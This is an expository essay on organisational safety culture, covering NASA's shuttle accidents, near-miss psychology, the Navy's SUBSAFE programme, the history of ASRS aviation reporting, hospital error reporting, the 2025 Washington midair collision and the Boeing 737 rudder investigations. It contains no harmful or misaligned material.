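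*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history, notes that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents, so the comparison is not an independent test of her theory. The dates, labels and missed deadlines, which come from NASA's own records, still support her account. One important difference between the two histories is that the booster engineers recorded their growing worry in a series of documents before Challenger, whereas the board found nothing similar for foam.

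The pattern recurred although NASA had made many changes after Challenger. It transferred or retired the managers involved, collected data on anomalies and set up a new safety office. But the office lacked the authority that investigators had recommended, and safety staff at the space centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were checking. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that an independent team had warned in 1999 that the Shuttle programme was using past success to justify taking more risk. The reforms may have made people less aware of danger, because so many new procedures made it easier to believe that someone had dealt with the problem.

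### Asking engineers to prove the danger

Normally, those who want to launch must show that it is safe. In both accidents, managers reversed this and asked worried engineers to show that it was unsafe.

On the evening before Challenger's launch, 34 people in three places discussed the forecast by telephone for two and a half hours. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (about 12°C). A NASA manager, Lawrence Mulloy, replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" The engineers could not quantify the effect of cold. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that he could say only that it was "away from goodness in the current data base". Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, voted without the engineers, and withdrew the recommendation. Nobody spoke when a NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add.

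The engineers assessing the damage to Columbia were in an even worse position. They wanted images of the wing from the Defense Department, but managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" without explaining how, even though only the images could have shown whether the need was real.

By the earlier decision rule, if a disaster is a thousand times as bad as a delay, a case for stopping needs to show only that the danger may exceed one in a thousand. Under the reversal, engineers must prove that the Shuttle would probably fail, which raises that threshold about 500 times. This also penalises people for lacking data that nobody in the organisation thought worth collecting. In both cases the engineers did have one strong argument, that the conditions lay outside all previous experience, and nuclear operators may shut down a reactor on that ground alone.

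### How people judge a lucky escape

Historical cases cannot show whether NASA was unusual, because investigators examined its decisions already knowing the outcomes. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University tested the same tendency experimentally in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked students, NASA staff and contractors to assess the manager of an imaginary unmanned space mission who, under time pressure, had skipped a peer review and not investigated a possible design flaw.

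Each participant read one of three endings. In the first, the mission went smoothly. In the second, the flaw caused trouble after launch, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in a favourable position. In the third, the sun was in the wrong place and the spacecraft was lost. The manager made the same decisions in all three. Participants rated him about as highly after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, and much lower after the loss.

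In a further experiment, participants themselves had to decide whether to drive a rover on Mars when a dust storm might wreck its wheels. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. The same probability of wheel failure felt less dangerous to them, although they had not concluded that it was lower. This is a problem for risk analysis, because a team can report the right probability and still become more relaxed about the risk.

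The way people describe a near miss can reverse its effect on how much risk they take. In experiments on hurricanes and oil drilling, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that people took more risk after an event they saw as a disaster avoided, and more precautions after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened. These were short exercises with imaginary stakes, so they provide little evidence of how long either effect lasts in a real organisation. They still suggest that a report on a near miss should describe the harm that was narrowly avoided as well as the good result.

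### Practices that keep the awareness alive

The British psychologist James Reason used the term "chronic unease" for a lasting wariness that does not depend on recent accidents. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) he wrote that "chronic unease is the price of safety". This wariness is hard to maintain because a safe organisation gives its staff few reminders of danger. Fruhen, Flin and McLeod (2014) divided the idea into pessimism, a tendency to worry, vigilance, flexible thinking and the ability to imagine what might go wrong. Some of these are personal traits, which may help an organisation choose managers but give it little to practise.

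The US Navy has tried to build wariness of failure into its rules. The submarine USS Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 with all 129 people on board, and the Navy's inquiry thought a pipe had probably burst and let in seawater. In response, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that covers the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out and allow it to recover from flooding. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the programme in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011).

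SUBSAFE staff retell the story of Thresher in training every year, so that people born after 1963 know why the rules exist. The programme also requires "objective quality evidence" for each critical part, such as a measurement or test result that someone else can verify, and does not accept an experienced engineer's confidence in its place. Because a missing record is enough to hold up certification, the burden of proof stays on those who say a submarine is safe, which NASA's managers failed to ensure for their own programme.

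Authority is also divided. The manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule cannot waive a safety requirement alone. Technical experts set the requirements, and a separate safety office checks compliance. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that his engineering office held the technical authority (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*).

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer, notes that the Navy had not certified Scorpion under SUBSAFE, partly because of schedule pressure. At the old rate the Navy would have lost about 20 submarines in the next 60 years, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. However, most of the earlier losses came before the end of the Second World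 War, in much cruder vessels. Better design must account for some of the improvement, and nobody can separate the effect of the annual retelling from that of the inspections.

According to NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003), an agency team studied the SUBSAFE programme closely in the second half of 2002. The team's interim report is dated 20 December, 27 days before Columbia's last launch.

A pre-mortem is a simple exercise that the psychologist Gary Klein described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Before a project begins, the leader tells the team to imagine that it has already failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading out one reason each until all of them have been listed. Because the exercise assumes failure, naming a weakness is seen as helpful rather than disloyal.

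Klein reports that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying reasons for it. The 1989 experiments behind this claim measured the explanations people produced, so they could not show whether those explanations would prove correct. In a later study by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), a pre-mortem, in which people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why, reduced their confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism did. Pre-mortems are therefore a reasonable remedy for overconfidence, but people can list only the failures they can imagine.

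Long quiet periods need particular attention because a fall in reported problems may mean that there are fewer problems, or that people have stopped noticing or mentioning them. Dekker and colleagues recommend regular meetings about risk even when the safety statistics show no cause for concern. Holding these meetings on fixed dates means that nobody has to feel worried before one takes place. Dekker and colleagues also advise giving someone the authority and resources to contradict the accepted view, and bringing in people from other backgrounds, who may question things that the regular staff no longer notice.

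### Measuring the awareness

Timothy Vogus and Kathleen Sutcliffe developed the best-known measure, the Safety Organizing Scale, in 2007. Nurses rate how well nine statements describe their ward, including one about whether they spend time identifying activities they do not want to go wrong and another about whether they discuss mistakes and how to learn from them. The researchers surveyed 1,685 nurses on 125 wards in 13 American hospitals. Wards with higher scores reported fewer medication errors and patient falls over the following six months.

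In a second paper that year, covering 78 wards in ten hospitals, they found that the link with fewer medication errors was stronger where nurses trusted their manager. It was also stronger on wards that made more use of care pathways, which are standard plans for treating particular conditions. Wary staff and standard procedures therefore seem to work well together, although one might expect procedures to make people less attentive.

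These results show that the scale measures something connected with later performance. Because the survey came first, the errors in those six months cannot have caused the answers. But a ward with enough staff or less seriously ill patients might have both higher scores and fewer errors, even if the nurses' habits made no difference. The study also counted only reported errors, which would be low on a ward where people were afraid to report them. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that improved the habits on some wards and not on others. Because the scale covers all five principles of high reliability, the results also cannot isolate the contribution of preoccupation with failure.

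### What constant vigilance costs

An organisation that stops at the right threshold will have many false alarms. If each stop responds to a one-in-500 danger, 499 of every 500 stops will turn out to have been unnecessary. Each may still have been the correct decision, but this is hard to explain to people who repeatedly miss deadlines as a result. Dekker and his co-authors accept that an organisation could not meet its obligations if it acted on every uncertain warning, but add that one which always explains warnings away is running a much greater risk than it realises.

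Too many alarms also make people ignore the important ones. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reported in 2013 that an estimated 85% to 99% of alarms from medical devices required no action. The best response is to make stopping less disruptive, since a lower *C* justifies stopping at a lower *p*. A jet that a deckhand waves off can usually circle and land a few minutes later, so the Navy can thank him even when he is wrong. A space launch is much harder to interrupt, and NASA would have done better to pay for the missing tests years earlier.

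Vigilance can also be tiring. In a study of 50 hospital wards, Vogus and colleagues (2014) found that nurses on wards with better safety habits were less emotionally exhausted where harmful incidents were common, but more exhausted where incidents were rare. Staff may find it hard to keep looking for trouble that seldom appears, and awareness is most likely to fade on quiet wards. Rotating the work could help, as could telling staff what their reports have changed.

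Another objection is that vigilance turns into a ritual. Roberts finds it disconcerting that "HRO" has become a marketing label, and she quotes Karl Weick's warning that treating it as a catchword "makes thinking seem unnecessary". NASA told the Columbia investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem, but the investigators found that the programme did not work that way. An organisation can check this simply by counting how often people have used such a power and finding out what happened to them afterwards. If nobody has stopped anything for years, the power may not exist in practice. The annual retelling of the Thresher story is a ritual with some value, but SUBSAFE combines it with evidence that outsiders can inspect.

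Talk of disaster can also frighten people into silence. Some of Thiokol's engineers testified that management's authority had intimidated them, and others thought they were in the wrong specialism to speak. The counterargument is that unease should make managers more willing to listen, which fits the finding that safety habits help most on wards where nurses trust their manager. During Columbia's last flight, NASA managers cancelled the first request to the Defense Department for pictures. They apologised to the department because the engineers had not gone through "proper channels", and promised that it would not happen again.

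## Reporting events that fit no known category

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport near Washington through cloud and turbulence. When a controller cleared the crew for the approach, they took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet. That altitude was safe only nearer the airport, and the plane hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach at night and barely missed the mountain. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on confidential reporting, recounts that they discovered this only after landing. United had recently started an internal safety reporting programme, so the crew reported the incident and the airline warned all its pilots. According to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), the FAA also heard about it. But the industry had no accepted way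 to pass on such a warning, and other airlines did not receive it.

The mistake was hard to classify because no equipment had failed and each side thought it was following the rules. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, pilots had become so used to help from controllers that they often did not know exactly where they were in relation to high ground. FAA witnesses, however, testified that the captain was still responsible for staying clear of it. They said flight 514 had been doing its own navigation, so the controller did not have to delay the clearance or attach an altitude limit. The government's approach chart showed the higher minimum altitudes on its map but not on its side view. The US Air Force had questioned the FAA's procedures for instrument approaches as early as 1967. Inspecting an aircraft could not have revealed that pilots and controllers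 were using the same phrase with different ideas of who was keeping the aircraft clear of the ground.

### How the national system works

The accident persuaded the industry and the government that they needed a shared reporting system. The FAA announced one in May 1975, NASA agreed in August to run it, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

Anyone involved in aviation may report, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, they can describe hazardous situations as well as unsafe events, so a pilot can report a confusing chart before it has misled anyone. The form has fixed fields for details such as the weather, the light and the class of airspace, and a space for the reporter's own account. Reporters give their names on a strip at the top, which NASA date-stamps and returns as proof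 of filing, keeping no record of who filed.

Federal regulations forbid the FAA to use a report, or information derived from it, to take enforcement action against anyone, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns about a violation from another source, such as radar, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has committed no other in the previous five years, and it does not cover crimes, accidents or a pilot's lack of competence. Because filing a report takes little effort and may spare them a penalty, pilots have a reason to do so even when they think nobody noticed the error.

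Two analysts read every report within three to five days, according to NASA (2021). Every analyst has at least ten years' experience in a job such as flying, air traffic control or maintenance. They combine reports of the same event to compare a pilot's version with a controller's, and sometimes interview the reporter by telephone. They also remove anything that could identify the reporter, which takes judgement because an identifying detail may also be what makes the event worth knowing about. They then code the report, and many reports go into a public database.

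Urgent hazards follow a faster route. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, explains that analysts flag issues in seven categories that need immediate action, and may then alert the FAA or whoever else could fix the problem. NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. In the system's first three months, Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) issued 130 alerts and received 108 replies, 70 of which reported that action was under way.

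Those first 130 alerts came from 1,464 reports, or about one for every 11. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), in February 2026 the system received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 246. Part of the change is probably progress, since the first reporters were describing hazards that had accumulated for years. But analysts now also have to divide their attention between an unusual report and many more routine ones.

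### Why NASA runs it, and what the numbers mean

The FAA pays for the system but saw from the start that it should not be the one to run it, because pilots would hesitate to admit mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences. NASA had no such power, and its researchers wanted the data for their work on human error. Linda Connell, a former director of the system, told AOPA that the rules strengthened pilots' trust by naming NASA as the recipient of reports, rather than an unspecified third party.

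NASA also argues that when a reporting system sits inside a single company, worries about legal liability can distort an investigation, and the company may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad. NASA is not a neutral judge of its own system, but the United case shows how a lesson can fail to reach the rest of an industry even when the company handles it well internally.

The reports are not a representative sample of what happens in the air, as NASA acknowledges. The number of reports depends on two quantities:

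reports = events × share of events that someone notices and reports

Suppose that 100 risky events occur in one year and people report 10% of them. The next year there are only 60 such events, but after a publicity campaign people report 25%. Reports rise from 10 to 15 even though events fall by 40%. In practice, nobody knows what share of events people report, so the totals cannot give a rate or a reliable trend. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, likewise does not treat its totals as evidence of either.

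A single report can establish that something is possible. The United crew's account showed that a competent crew could misunderstand the clearance, and this was just as useful whether or not anyone knew how often it happened.

### What fixed categories leave out

The boxes on a reporting form reflect what its designers expected, so they work well for counting familiar problems. When a failure is unforeseen, the form may have no box for the most important fact, or the fact may go in a box that makes the event look ordinary. Someone classifying the United report might have ticked "night", "approach" and "wrong altitude" and filed it with many routine lapses. The confusion over what the clearance meant would have appeared only in the crew's own words.

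Free text also helps analysts searching old reports after a crash, because it can include details that the form did not ask for. A human reader can also notice that an account is odd without having a category for it. However, experienced readers may interpret a strange account as a familiar pattern because they expect to see one, and they cannot remember every report in an archive that has received more than 2.3 million.

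Language models may help analysts handle the size of the archive. A keyword search for "wake turbulence" will miss a report in which the pilot wrote only that the aircraft suddenly rolled, whereas a language model can match passages by meaning. It could also group reports that describe the same hazard in different words, and analysts could then decide whether the resemblance matters.

It is hard to test whether this works for unforeseen failures. Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) used ASRS reports for a related task in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*. A user chooses an outcome, such as a damaged aircraft, and a language model writes a scenario that might lead to it, with links to the most similar real reports. Giving the model a few examples improved how well its output met the required format and content by about 52%.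 The researchers measured realism by comparing each scenario with held-back real reports.

This measure favours scenarios that resemble something in the archive, which an unforeseen failure might not. Mascia and colleagues say that by "novel" they mean a new combination of known factors, not an unknown type of failure. To keep their prompts short, they also left out the fields that describe a second aircraft, which makes the method poorly suited to near collisions. They did not test whether a model can find an overlooked warning in the archive. Researchers could test this by giving a model only the reports filed before a known accident, then counting how many real precursors and how many false leads it picked out.

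### Hospital problems that nobody passes on

A good form and attentive readers are of no use if people do not report. In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson set out to test whether better hospital teams make fewer drug errors. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) describes how she compared eight units in two hospitals. Investigators counted drug errors over six months, using patients' records and what staff told them, and staff answered a questionnaire about how their unit worked.

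The units with better leadership had more recorded errors. To find out why, Edmondson sent in another researcher, who knew neither the error counts nor the questionnaire results. He found that staff in some units discussed mistakes openly, while staff in others expected to be blamed for them. The open units tended to have more recorded errors. Edmondson concluded that good leaders had made people more willing to reveal mistakes, and that their teams were probably not making more of them.

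Eight units are too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences in how ill the patients were. The result also seems to conflict with the larger survey by Vogus and Sutcliffe, in which wards with better safety habits reported fewer errors. Both findings could be right, because good habits can prevent errors and also lead staff to report more of those that still occur, and either effect may be larger on a particular ward. A hospital that rewards low error counts may therefore be rewarding wards that don't report their errors.

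Fear only partly explains why people stay silent. Anita Tucker and Edmondson, in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003), report on 239 hours spent watching 26 nurses at nine hospitals. Most of the failures they saw were small problems, such as missing linen, faulty equipment or a drug that had not arrived. The nurses nearly always solved the immediate problem themselves, perhaps by borrowing supplies from another ward. In fewer than one case in ten, they also told someone who might remove the cause.

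Working around a supply problem is sensible for a busy nurse with a patient waiting. It also makes the nurse look competent, and managers tend to value people who cope without complaining. But managers hear less about a weakness the more skilfully staff work around it. The hospital has no record that the supply system is failing, and the next nurse runs into the same problem.

For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), the inspector general of the US health department used a review of the records of a sample of Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. The reviewers had identified cases in which care had harmed patients, and the inspector general asked the hospitals which of these they had recorded in any of their own systems. The hospitals had missed half, often because staff had not considered the event to be harm or, they said, because recording such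 events was not their usual practice. The hospitals investigated few of the events they did record, and made improvements after even fewer. The reviewers were looking for recognised kinds of harm, so hospitals are unlikely to do better at recording kinds that nobody has named yet.

### A collision with years of warnings on file

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided in the dark beside Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River, and the jet was about to land on runway 33. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026), the NTSB's chairwoman, told Congress that a helicopter over the river's eastern shore, at the route's maximum height of 200 feet, would pass only about 75 feet below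 a jet on the normal approach to runway 33.

Controllers usually relied on helicopter pilots to see the jets and keep clear of them. The helicopter's instructor said twice that he had the jet in sight, but the cockpit recording indicates that the crew did not know they were about to hit it.

Evidence of the danger had been accumulating for years. The NTSB found that helicopters and commercial aircraft came close to each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, during 944,179 commercial operations (Michigan Public, 2025). In 85 cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. Homendy said at the time that the data came from a voluntary reporting system (FlightGlobal), but the final analysis attributes an equivalent figure of 390 encounters a month to an automated system that tracks aircraft positions.

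Pilots reported far fewer encounters than the automatic system recorded. A search of one major reporting programme for airline pilots found only about 18 reports a year of close calls with helicopters near the airport. Many of the automatically recorded encounters may have looked safe from the cockpit, since the system counted aircraft up to a nautical mile apart. But someone reading only the pilots' reports would have had little idea how often helicopters and jets came near each other.

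The written reports contained details that the position data lacked. Pilots and controllers described confusing radio calls, helicopters flying too high, and the strain on one controller handling both helicopters and jets. In July 2015 someone reported to the ASRS a near miss between a helicopter and an aircraft circling to land on runway 33, the same manoeuvre the jet was making when it was hit.

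The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to most of this information. Its software for detecting risky encounters generated 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They focused on whether anyone had broken a rule, and a helicopter whose pilot has accepted responsibility for keeping clear can pass very close to a jet without breaking one. They did not normally look up the voluntary reports. Gizmodo notes that officials examined the close calls case by case, which made it hard to see that so many involved the same route.

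After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in 2013, close to where the 2025 collision happened, controllers at the airport formed a working group and proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled getting no explanation of why senior managers had not adopted it. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart to warn pilots. The controllers were concerned about a danger in the air, but the FAA refused on the grounds that "hotspots are associated with ground or surface movement".

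FAA policy required a yearly review of the helicopter routes, which should have provided another chance to notice the problem, but the agency could not produce a record of any such review for Washington. The tower's operations manager testified that controllers would "just make it work" when there was too much traffic. Like the nurses who borrowed supplies, the controllers kept the system running and so made its weakness less obvious to the people above them.

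Other organisations had even less information. The regional airline, PSA, studied its own pilots' reports but had no access to the FAA's position data. The Army did not monitor its helicopters' flight data, so it did not know how often they flew above the permitted height. Airliners carry equipment that issues an instruction to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close, and helicopters near the airport regularly triggered these instructions. The helicopter pilots might never find out, because their own aircraft often lacked the equipment. When one operator learned that its helicopters had triggered these instructions, it changed its procedures.

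In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB listed the FAA's placement of the route first, followed by its failures to review the routes and the data regularly and to act on recommendations. Controllers had picked out the right stretch of river years earlier, which hindsight cannot explain. This was a failure to use available knowledge, the kind Schulman thinks managers should worry about most. Hindsight bias is still a concern, as it is after any accident, because thousands of encounters had ended safely and lucky escapes tend to reassure people. The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close" for comparing airports. It removed that stretch of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the collision.

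The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of them. It also wants the agency to tell everyone involved in such an event promptly, while the records still exist. These measures would make this danger much easier to see but would help less with dangers that do not involve distance between aircraft, which is a reason to keep reading the narratives.

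### Who decides what was an honest mistake

People are more willing to report mistakes if they know what will happen to them afterwards. In a just culture, people can report honest mistakes without being punished, but reckless acts are still sanctioned. If other competent people would have made the same mistake, punishing one of them leaves the cause in place and discourages everyone else from reporting. Protecting every act would also be unacceptable, because neither passengers nor other pilots would trust a system that excused someone for flying drunk.

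In most cases, it is less clear whether an individual is to blame. James Reason recommended a substitution test, which is to consider whether someone else with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, blaming the individual achieves little.

The Washington collision shows how awkward it can be to classify an unsafe act. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes said he had an aircraft in sight before he had seen it, if he knew it was far away and no immediate threat. The NTSB thinks the instructor on the accident helicopter had probably developed the same habit. FAA rules forbid this, and because a pilot does it on purpose, it might count as an intentional unsafe act and lose protection. But the habit also kept traffic moving, as everyone wanted, and other experienced pilots might well have done the same. The pilot would then pass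 the substitution test. The test's weakness is that a dangerous habit passes more easily as it becomes more common. It is still useful if managers treat a common habit as a sign that the organisation needs to change.

Sidney Dekker argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that the hard question is who gets to decide whether an act was honest or reckless. Whoever judges it usually knows how it ended, and the same words on the radio that seemed harmless on hundreds of flights look negligent after 67 deaths. A fellow pilot, a manager protecting the company and a prosecutor may also judge the same act differently. An organisation can reduce the problem by agreeing beforehand who will decide, and by excluding anyone whose own conduct is in question. Airline reporting programmes in the United States generally rest on an agreement between the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA, so that no one party sets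 the terms. But such an agreement does not bind a criminal court, and bereaved families may reasonably want more than an assurance that those involved have learned from the accident.

A formal promise of protection may also cover only some of the ways staff raise safety concerns. Controllers at the Washington tower said they were comfortable using their confidential reporting programme, which received about 40 reports a year concerning the airport. Yet some FAA staff told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety issues. One specialist, who described being harassed for objecting to unsafe practices, would not speak until her retirement was final. After the collision the FAA reassigned the tower's managers, which the NTSB thought inconsistent with a good safety culture. The tower's own staff had raised the alarm and more senior officials had failed to act, which weakens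 the argument that the tower's managers should answer for ignored warnings.

Investigators found little sign that the Army's pilots were afraid to raise safety concerns, and the pilots said they felt free to take them to their officers. But the brigade's safety manager said they had filed no formal hazard reports in the year before the collision. The pilots offered no reason. Research elsewhere suggests that pilots may also be put off by the effort of filing a report, or by doubt that anything will change. The NTSB recommended that the Army survey its helicopter pilots to find out why.

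## Finding a cause that was on nobody's list

After someone reports an odd event, the organisation still has to find out why it happened. Investigators normally compare the evidence with the causes they know about and rule them out one by one. If the real cause is a mechanism that nobody has described, they will either rule out every known cause or be left with a wrong one only because the evidence against it is weak.

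### Who investigates

In the United States, the FAA regulates airlines and aircraft makers, and the NTSB investigates their accidents. According to the NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, USAir Flight 427* (1999), the Board's duties include evaluating how well other government agencies protect transport safety. An accident may raise doubts about a design the FAA approved, and the FAA would find it awkward to judge its own approval. The Board can recommend changes but cannot require them, and the FAA decides whether to turn its recommendations into rules.

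No investigator employs experts on every aircraft, so the Board invites organisations with relevant knowledge to join as "parties". After USAir flight 427 crashed, these included the airline, the pilots' union, the FAA, Boeing, and Parker Hannifin, which made the rudder's hydraulic valve. Parties supply staff and equipment, take part in tests and submit their own conclusions, but the Board alone decides the probable cause. It does not admit lawyers or insurers, but it still relies on companies that may later be sued over the accident. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000) criticised this conflict of interest.

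Under the international rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the sole aim of an air accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. American law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Safety investigators don't need to find someone responsible, as courts do, so they can name a cause that was nobody's fault.

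### A crash without an explanation

On 3 March 1991, United Airlines flight 585, a Boeing 737, was about to land at Colorado Springs when it rolled to the right and dived into the ground. All 25 people on board died. The flight recorder stored only five kinds of data and did not record the rudder's position or the angle of bank. Fire had left the hydraulic unit that moved the rudder too damaged for investigators to run. Pilots had twice reported uncommanded rudder movements during the previous week, and mechanics had replaced a part each time.

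The Board mainly suspected either a fault in the flight controls or a rotor, a rolling tube of air that forms when strong winds cross mountains. In December 1992 the Board announced that it "could not identify conclusive evidence to explain the loss" of the aircraft. Flight Safety Foundation's *U.S. Report* (1993) relayed this finding to the rest of the industry.

Because the Board left the question open, others could test both ideas. The Board had asked for a study of the local winds, and in early 1997 government and university scientists measured rotors around Colorado Springs. The strongest turned at 0.05 radians per second, while simulations had shown that a 737 would become extremely hard to control at about 0.6. Winds on the day of the crash were up to three times as strong as those in the study. Since a rotor's strength rises in proportion to the wind, a rotor that day could have reached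 about 0.15, a quarter of the level in the simulations. The rotor had been a reasonable explanation in 1992, and if the Board had named it as the cause, people would have had much less reason to keep examining the rudder.

### A valve that passed its tests

On 8 September 1994, USAir flight 427, a Boeing 737, was approaching Pittsburgh in clear weather when it flew through the wake of another airliner. It rolled left and crashed, killing all 132 people on board. The aircraft's movements suggested that the rudder had swung fully to the left and stayed there. Either a pilot had held the pedal down or the rudder had moved without a command from the pilots.

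Investigators found no sign of a bomb, a fire, a bird strike or a collision. In autumn 1995, test pilots flew a 737 through another jet's wake about 150 times. They found the encounters routine but said an unexpected one might startle a crew. By July 1996, according to The Roanoke Times, investigators had also looked at more than 50 other incidents in which a 737 had rolled unexpectedly.

Investigators then examined the servo valve, which directs hydraulic fluid to push the rudder left or right. It has two sliding parts, one inside the other, within a housing. The designers intended that if either slide jammed, the other would cancel its effect. The valve from flight 427 survived the crash and passed the manufacturer's acceptance test. It also worked normally when investigators put gas in its fluid and shook the unit with loads like those of a wake. Fine dirt made it stiffer but did not jam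 it.

The investigators then tried to jam a similar valve with small chips of metal and other materials. The valve sheared through nearly all of them. One chip of hardened steel did jam it, but left a visible mark, and the valve from flight 427 had no such mark. The investigators could reasonably infer that the valve had not jammed.

In January 1996 the Board for the first time appointed a panel of outside specialists to review this work and suggest further tests. The panel recommended looking at temperature. An aircraft's hydraulic pump might overheat while the valve in the tail was very cold, and hot fluid entering the valve would make its inner parts expand before the housing did. Air & Space Magazine's *Probable Cause* explains that Boeing already required valves to survive such a "thermal shock" before accepting them.

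In August 1996 investigators cooled the valve from flight 427 to −40°C and injected fluid at about 77°C. It responded normally to three commands, but at the end of the fourth it stuck in the full left position for about five seconds. It stuck again when they repeated the test, while a new valve worked normally under the same conditions. A test in October with better instruments gave a similar result. When they took the valve apart, they found no marks. A jam could evidently leave no trace, so the absence of marks was no longer evidence that the valve hadn't jammed in flight.

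A jammed slide was still only half of the mechanism, because the second slide was there to overcome such a jam. Nobody at the tests saw the rudder unit move the wrong way, but the instruments had recorded odd surges in the fluid flow. Boeing engineers studied the data and ran their own tests on a unit whose outer slide they had jammed on purpose. When they applied a fast, full command, the linkages inside the unit bent slightly, which let the inner slide travel past its intended stop and connect the wrong fluid passages. The rudder would then move opposite to the pilot's command.

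The Board confirmed this on 21 November 1996 by jamming three units with a tool. Six days later, an FAA order took effect that gave airlines ten days to check their 737s for jammed valves. According to a 1997 NTSB letter, the outer slide had to stick at a certain distance from its central position before the rudder would reverse. That distance differed between units and depended on whether the slide stuck on the side that extends the unit's piston or the side that retracts it.

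| Rudder unit | Smallest gap between outer slide and housing | Jam needed for reversal, extend side | Jam needed for reversal, retract side |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAir 427 | 3.3 micrometres | 12% of full travel | 41% |
| Eastwind 517 | 4.3 micrometres | 17% | 30% |
| New unit | 4.8 micrometres | 38% | 54% |

Earlier calculations had concentrated on both slides jamming together. In 1997, when seeking approval for a newer version of the 737, Boeing put the probability of a jammed inner slide at 2.36 × 10⁻³ and that of a jammed outer slide at 2.10 × 10⁻⁸. Multiplying them gives the chance of a double jam:

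(2.36 × 10⁻³) × (2.10 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹¹

On the same figures, a jam of the outer slide alone is more than 400 times as likely. It would reverse the rudder only if the slide stuck far enough off centre and the pilot then pushed a pedal quickly, as a pilot might when an aircraft swerves. Boeing had never seen an outer slide jam in service, so it had assumed one such failure for the calculation.

The thermal test did not reproduce the conditions of the accident. During a test flight at 35,000 feet in December 1996, the temperatures of the valve and the fluid entering it differed by no more than about eight degrees Celsius. In the laboratory, the difference had reached 100 degrees. Boeing later tested a valve with even tighter clearances, and it never jammed at a difference of less than about 81 degrees. The thermal test had shown that a reversal was physically possible, but not that one had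 happened over Pittsburgh.

### What the Eastwind crew could add

On 9 June 1996, two months before the first thermal tests, Eastwind Airlines flight 517 suddenly yawed and rolled to the right while descending towards Richmond, Virginia. The captain said he "stood pretty hard" on the left rudder pedal, which felt stiffer than usual, and the first officer saw him standing on it. The trouble stopped after about 12 seconds, and the 737 landed safely with 53 people on board.

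The crew survived partly because they were flying fast. Above a certain speed, a 737's wing controls can overcome a fully deflected rudder, and the Eastwind aircraft, unlike the two that crashed, was well above that speed.

The same aircraft had had rudder problems three times in the previous four weeks. According to The Seattle Times' *Grounded Eastwind Jet Is Back In Air* (1996), mechanics had replaced or adjusted parts each time and returned the aircraft to service. Replacing a suspect part is a sensible repair, but it can remove evidence of what went wrong. This time the Board, unusually, kept the whole aircraft on the ground for 22 days. The first tests did not identify the cause, and the cockpit voice recorder had recorded over the event. But investigators had an intact rudder unit and two pilots who could describe what had happened.

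The Board and Boeing both calculated from the flight data that the rudder had moved about 6 to 6.5 degrees to the right. The yaw damper, a device that makes small automatic corrections, could have moved it no more than about 4 degrees, even wrongly adjusted as it was. If the captain had stamped on the right pedal by mistake, a working rudder would have moved to about 9 degrees. A reversed valve with its outer slide jammed would have pushed the rudder with less force, and air pressure would have stopped it at about 6.5 degrees. This explanation fit both the flight data and a captain pushing hard on the left pedal.

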